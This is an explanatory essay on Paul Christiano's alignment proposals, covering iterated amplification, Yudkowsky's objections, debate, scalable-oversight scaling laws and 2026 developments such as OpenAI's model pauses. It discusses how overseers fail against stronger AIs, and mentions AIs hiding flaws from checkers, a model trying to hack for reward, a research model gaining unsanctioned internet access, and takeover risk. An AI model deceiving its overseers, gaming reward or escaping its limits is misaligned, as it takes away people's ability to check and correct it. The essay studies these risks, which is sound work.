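Stronger systems will need better safeguards, and Christiano expects AI to do a growing share of the work of finding them. In 2018 he proposed a specific training scheme in which each AI helps to produce an aligned successor. By 2022 he was making the less specific argument that AIs able to speed up AI research would speed up alignment research too. The scheme requires every AI in the chain to be trustworthy, whereas the later argument depends mostly on people being able to check what an AI gives them.

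### Iterated amplification

Some tasks are too hard for a person to do or even to judge, such as choosing between two plans for a city's transit system. Developers usually train an AI by showing it good answers or marking its attempts, and neither works if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed getting the answers from a person who works with several copies of the AI. One round goes like this:

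1. The person splits the question into easier ones, such as what each plan would cost and which districts it would serve badly.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question, deciding how much cost should count against convenience.
4. Developers train the AI to give the combined answer directly, without the person or the copies.

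The next round uses copies of the newly trained AI, so the team can take on harder questions. At the start, the AI answers at random and the person does all the work. Later, the AI may even take over splitting up the questions.

In every round, the person and the copies must together do better than a single copy, or the AI has nothing to learn from them. Even a small improvement can be enough, and Christiano and colleagues think that ten agents who beat one agent by 10% would still make a useful teacher. They add that copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, because developers train them only to solve the problem and don't have to manage office politics, though this assumes the copies are in fact trying to solve the problem.

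Training must also preserve alignment. The new AI learns to match the team's answers but may reach them in a completely different way, so the person's careful steps don't guarantee that it answers for the right reasons. Suppose each round has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, independently of the other rounds. Alignment then has about a 90% chance of surviving ten rounds, but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred. Each round would have to be 99.9% reliable to give alignment a 90% chance of surviving a hundred rounds. Smaller gains per round also mean that more rounds are needed. An AI that improves by 10% a round takes about seven rounds to double its ability.

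Real rounds wouldn't be independent. A method that has worked nine times may well work a tenth time for the same reasons, which would make these figures too pessimistic. But reliability could also fall as the AI gets better at hiding its faults. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with an extra check, in which the person and the copies inspect the AI whenever it changes during training. They could catch a bad round before the next one builds on it, as long as the inspecting copies are still honest.

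Christiano and his co-authors tried the basic scheme on five small puzzles. One was to find the distance between two points in a network. In another, a fixed rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the AI has to say where an item ends up after dozens of steps. To find where it ends up after 40 steps, you can ask where it ends up after 20, and then where that item ends up after 20 more. An AI that has learnt to jump 20 steps can therefore supply the training answers for 40.

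The AI learnt to solve all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on which puzzle it was learning, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. So the scheme can work even though the AI learns from a teacher that keeps changing.

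The experiments are much weaker evidence about harder problems. A hand-written program stood in for the person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they learnt nothing about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. The AI was a small network trained on puzzles, which gave it no incentive to deceive, so the experiments didn't test whether an AI would stay aligned.

### Yudkowsky's challenges

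In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's proposal left too much unsettled. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer dealt with it but seemed to make another one worse. Yudkowsky couldn't see any single version of the proposal that dealt with them all, though he warned that he might have misunderstood it.

He also worried about the beginning of the chain. He argued that a person with an IQ of 100 couldn't build an aligned person with an IQ of 140 even in a thousand years, so an AI that can build better aligned AIs must be very capable, and dangerous, from the first step. Christiano answers objections like this by saying that the first AI would be subhuman and similar in kind to existing ones. That seems right for the early rounds, when the AI only has to answer easy subquestions, but it's less reassuring about the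 later ones, when the person contributes less and depends more on the copies.

Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties. He replied that most of them would also affect the alternatives, including the mathematical theory of rational agents that MIRI was working on, and that he seemed to be making steady progress. This is a good reason to work on the scheme rather than on something else, but it gives little reason to expect the scheme to be ready in time. Yudkowsky doubted that a complicated recursive method would work on the first try with only six extra months to stabilise it.

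### Speeding up both kinds of research

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects developers to train early transformative AIs on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects, with many people involved at first and fewer over time. An AI that has learnt to run experiments and find holes in arguments could do both for alignment researchers. His hope doesn't depend on alignment lasting through many rounds of training.

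Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that an AI could practise safe tasks millions of times and then safely move on to building nanotechnology. Christiano replies that people are unlikely to build a system that works this way. His version still has a gap, because a large project may offer an AI opportunities that none of its small tasks did.

Christiano grants that AIs may also fail where humans have, and extra speed alone may not help. Suppose a dangerous AI is two years of research away and a solution to alignment is three years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the dangerous system arrives after one year and the solution after eighteen months, which is still too late. For the solution to arrive first, AI has to speed up alignment research more than other AI research, or developers have to move enough of their AI workers to alignment.

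Weaker AIs could easily speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Developers can automatically test whether a new training method produces a model that writes better code, so it is easy to train AIs to find such methods. Nobody has a similar test for a new theory of why models deceive. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) warns that AIs' strategic and conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. Even if AIs become very good at this research, he thinks people may struggle to understand their solutions quickly enough to trust and use them.

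AI already helps with more technical work. Researchers at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) use it extensively, and in 2026 ARC was hiring somebody to lead further automation. This supports his forecast that AIs would become useful to alignment researchers before they could overpower humanity. But it doesn't show whether AIs can solve the problems researchers are stuck on.

### Checking the work of an untrusted AI

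If checking an idea is much easier than producing one, as Christiano argued in 2022, people could use an AI's good ideas without trusting it. Mathematics is the best case. Independent mathematicians used proof-checking programs to confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Williams reported, without having to trust the AI that helped find it. But a program can't check a claim such as "models trained this way will stay honest when they are far more capable", and waiting to see whether it comes true may be too dangerous.

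In most fields, researchers are also looking for honest mistakes. An accountant who easily spots a slip in the books may miss a fraud by somebody who knows what accountants look for. An untrusted AI might deliberately hide a flaw, or propose a sound method that leaves its own faults uncorrected. But Christiano writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that easy checking isn't part of his central plan, and that alignment can succeed in several ways.

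One way to make checking easier is to set AIs against each other. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, AIs argue for competing answers and a person judges between them. The person only has to recognise the better argument, which may be possible even if they couldn't have found it themselves. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says this sort of help could stop working, because at some point people may be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI adviser points it out. They would then be unable to tell whether the adviser had found a real threat or raised a false alarm. Nobody knows how capable AI has to be for this to happen.

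Irving, now chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution, debated Yudkowsky at a conference in August 2026. According to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky said that current human institutions were more or less incapable of aligning superhuman AI, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

### How large a gap can an overseer handle?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) quantifies the problem by treating oversight as a game between a weaker AI and a stronger one. The players have Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind is expected to score about 9% of the available points. A model's skill at a particular oversight game rises with its general ability, but stays flat while the model is too weak to play and after it has mastered the game.

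The study also covers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels calculated these chances of success:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---:|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game with hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

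The overseer's chances of success fall further when the systems being overseen are stronger. These estimates come from a mathematical model fitted to four games, so they may be far off for a real laboratory, which can run many checks and combine them. The overseer does about five times as well in debate as in the game about backdoors (hidden ways into a program), and the backdoor game looks more like what a developer would worry about.

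Christiano's picture of gradual progress suggests closing a large gap in small steps. This helps only up to a point, as an invented example shows. Suppose the rules favour the overseer by 400 points, giving it an even chance against an AI 400 points stronger. Suppose also that every step must succeed and that the steps are independent.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
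|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 400 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 points | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 40 points | 89% | 31% |

Two steps are better than one because each is much easier. Ten are worse because every extra step adds another chance to fail, and even an overseer as strong as its opponent would fail about 9% of the time. Gradual progress makes small steps possible, but developers also need a method that almost never fails when the gap between overseer and opponent is small.

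*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap if AIs help people follow the research, or widen it by producing more work that needs oversight. A company may also have the staff and tools for good oversight but not use them because it decides that oversight costs too much.

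### Christiano's view in 2026

Patel reports that Christiano now expects the next few generations of models to benefit from better graders and from fixes for the tricks models use to get undeserved reward. But he gives no single approach better than even odds of working for superintelligence, so the hope is that AIs will find the solution. One section of the interview is titled "The best plan we have is to build the plane as we fly it".

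In *Returning to ARC*, published earlier in the year, Christiano put the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He meant that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. The two estimates are compatible, because several methods can be fairly promising together even if each is doubtful. Three independent methods with a 40% chance each would give a 78% chance that at least one works. But Christiano thinks similar methods are likely to fail together, which makes having several less useful. He also sees a very good chance that the methods could work in principle but developers don't apply them well enough.

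Christiano now doubts a central part of his own argument, the hope that seeing how their methods break down will inspire people to find a fix. "At this point I wouldn't bet on it," he writes. He argues that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack the AI company Hugging Face for reward and one that would try to take over the US government, because the later model is just smarter. If so, the dangerous kind of failure has already appeared in weaker systems, much as premise 2 predicts, and researchers may learn little from seeing more of it.

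Christiano therefore wants people to do some of the thinking now. He expects that slowing down after existing methods fail would give people months or years rather than decades, and that immediate threats would take up much of their attention. He thinks AI would help, but not enough to make preparation irrelevant. ARC hopes its explanations of neural networks will let developers predict how a model will act in new situations and train it accordingly. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

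### Whether developers heed warnings

Yudkowsky predicts that the people running AI systems will misread warnings, or that others will continue even if one developer stops. Christiano shares much of this worry. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance probably aren't mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. He also said the risk of a takeover within a year would be significantly more than 10% if developers proceeded at full speed.

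He also thinks slowing down in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be painful, partly because somebody could steal the powerful AI a cautious company was holding back. Patel reports that he wants companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as saying there is "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth.

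OpenAI acted on two warnings in autumn 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

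These decisions count against the bleakest version of Yudkowsky's prediction. A company facing strong competition noticed problems, took them seriously and accepted a delay. Christiano had asked the world, when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that September, to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October, but it is much harder for them to tell whether OpenAI fixed the underlying problem or only the behaviour its tests had caught.

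Neither decision bound OpenAI's competitors. An eleven-day pause sacrifices fairly little progress today, but Christiano thinks progress could be almost twenty times faster in an intelligence explosion. The same pause would then sacrifice about seven months of progress at today's pace, giving a rival that kept going a much larger lead.
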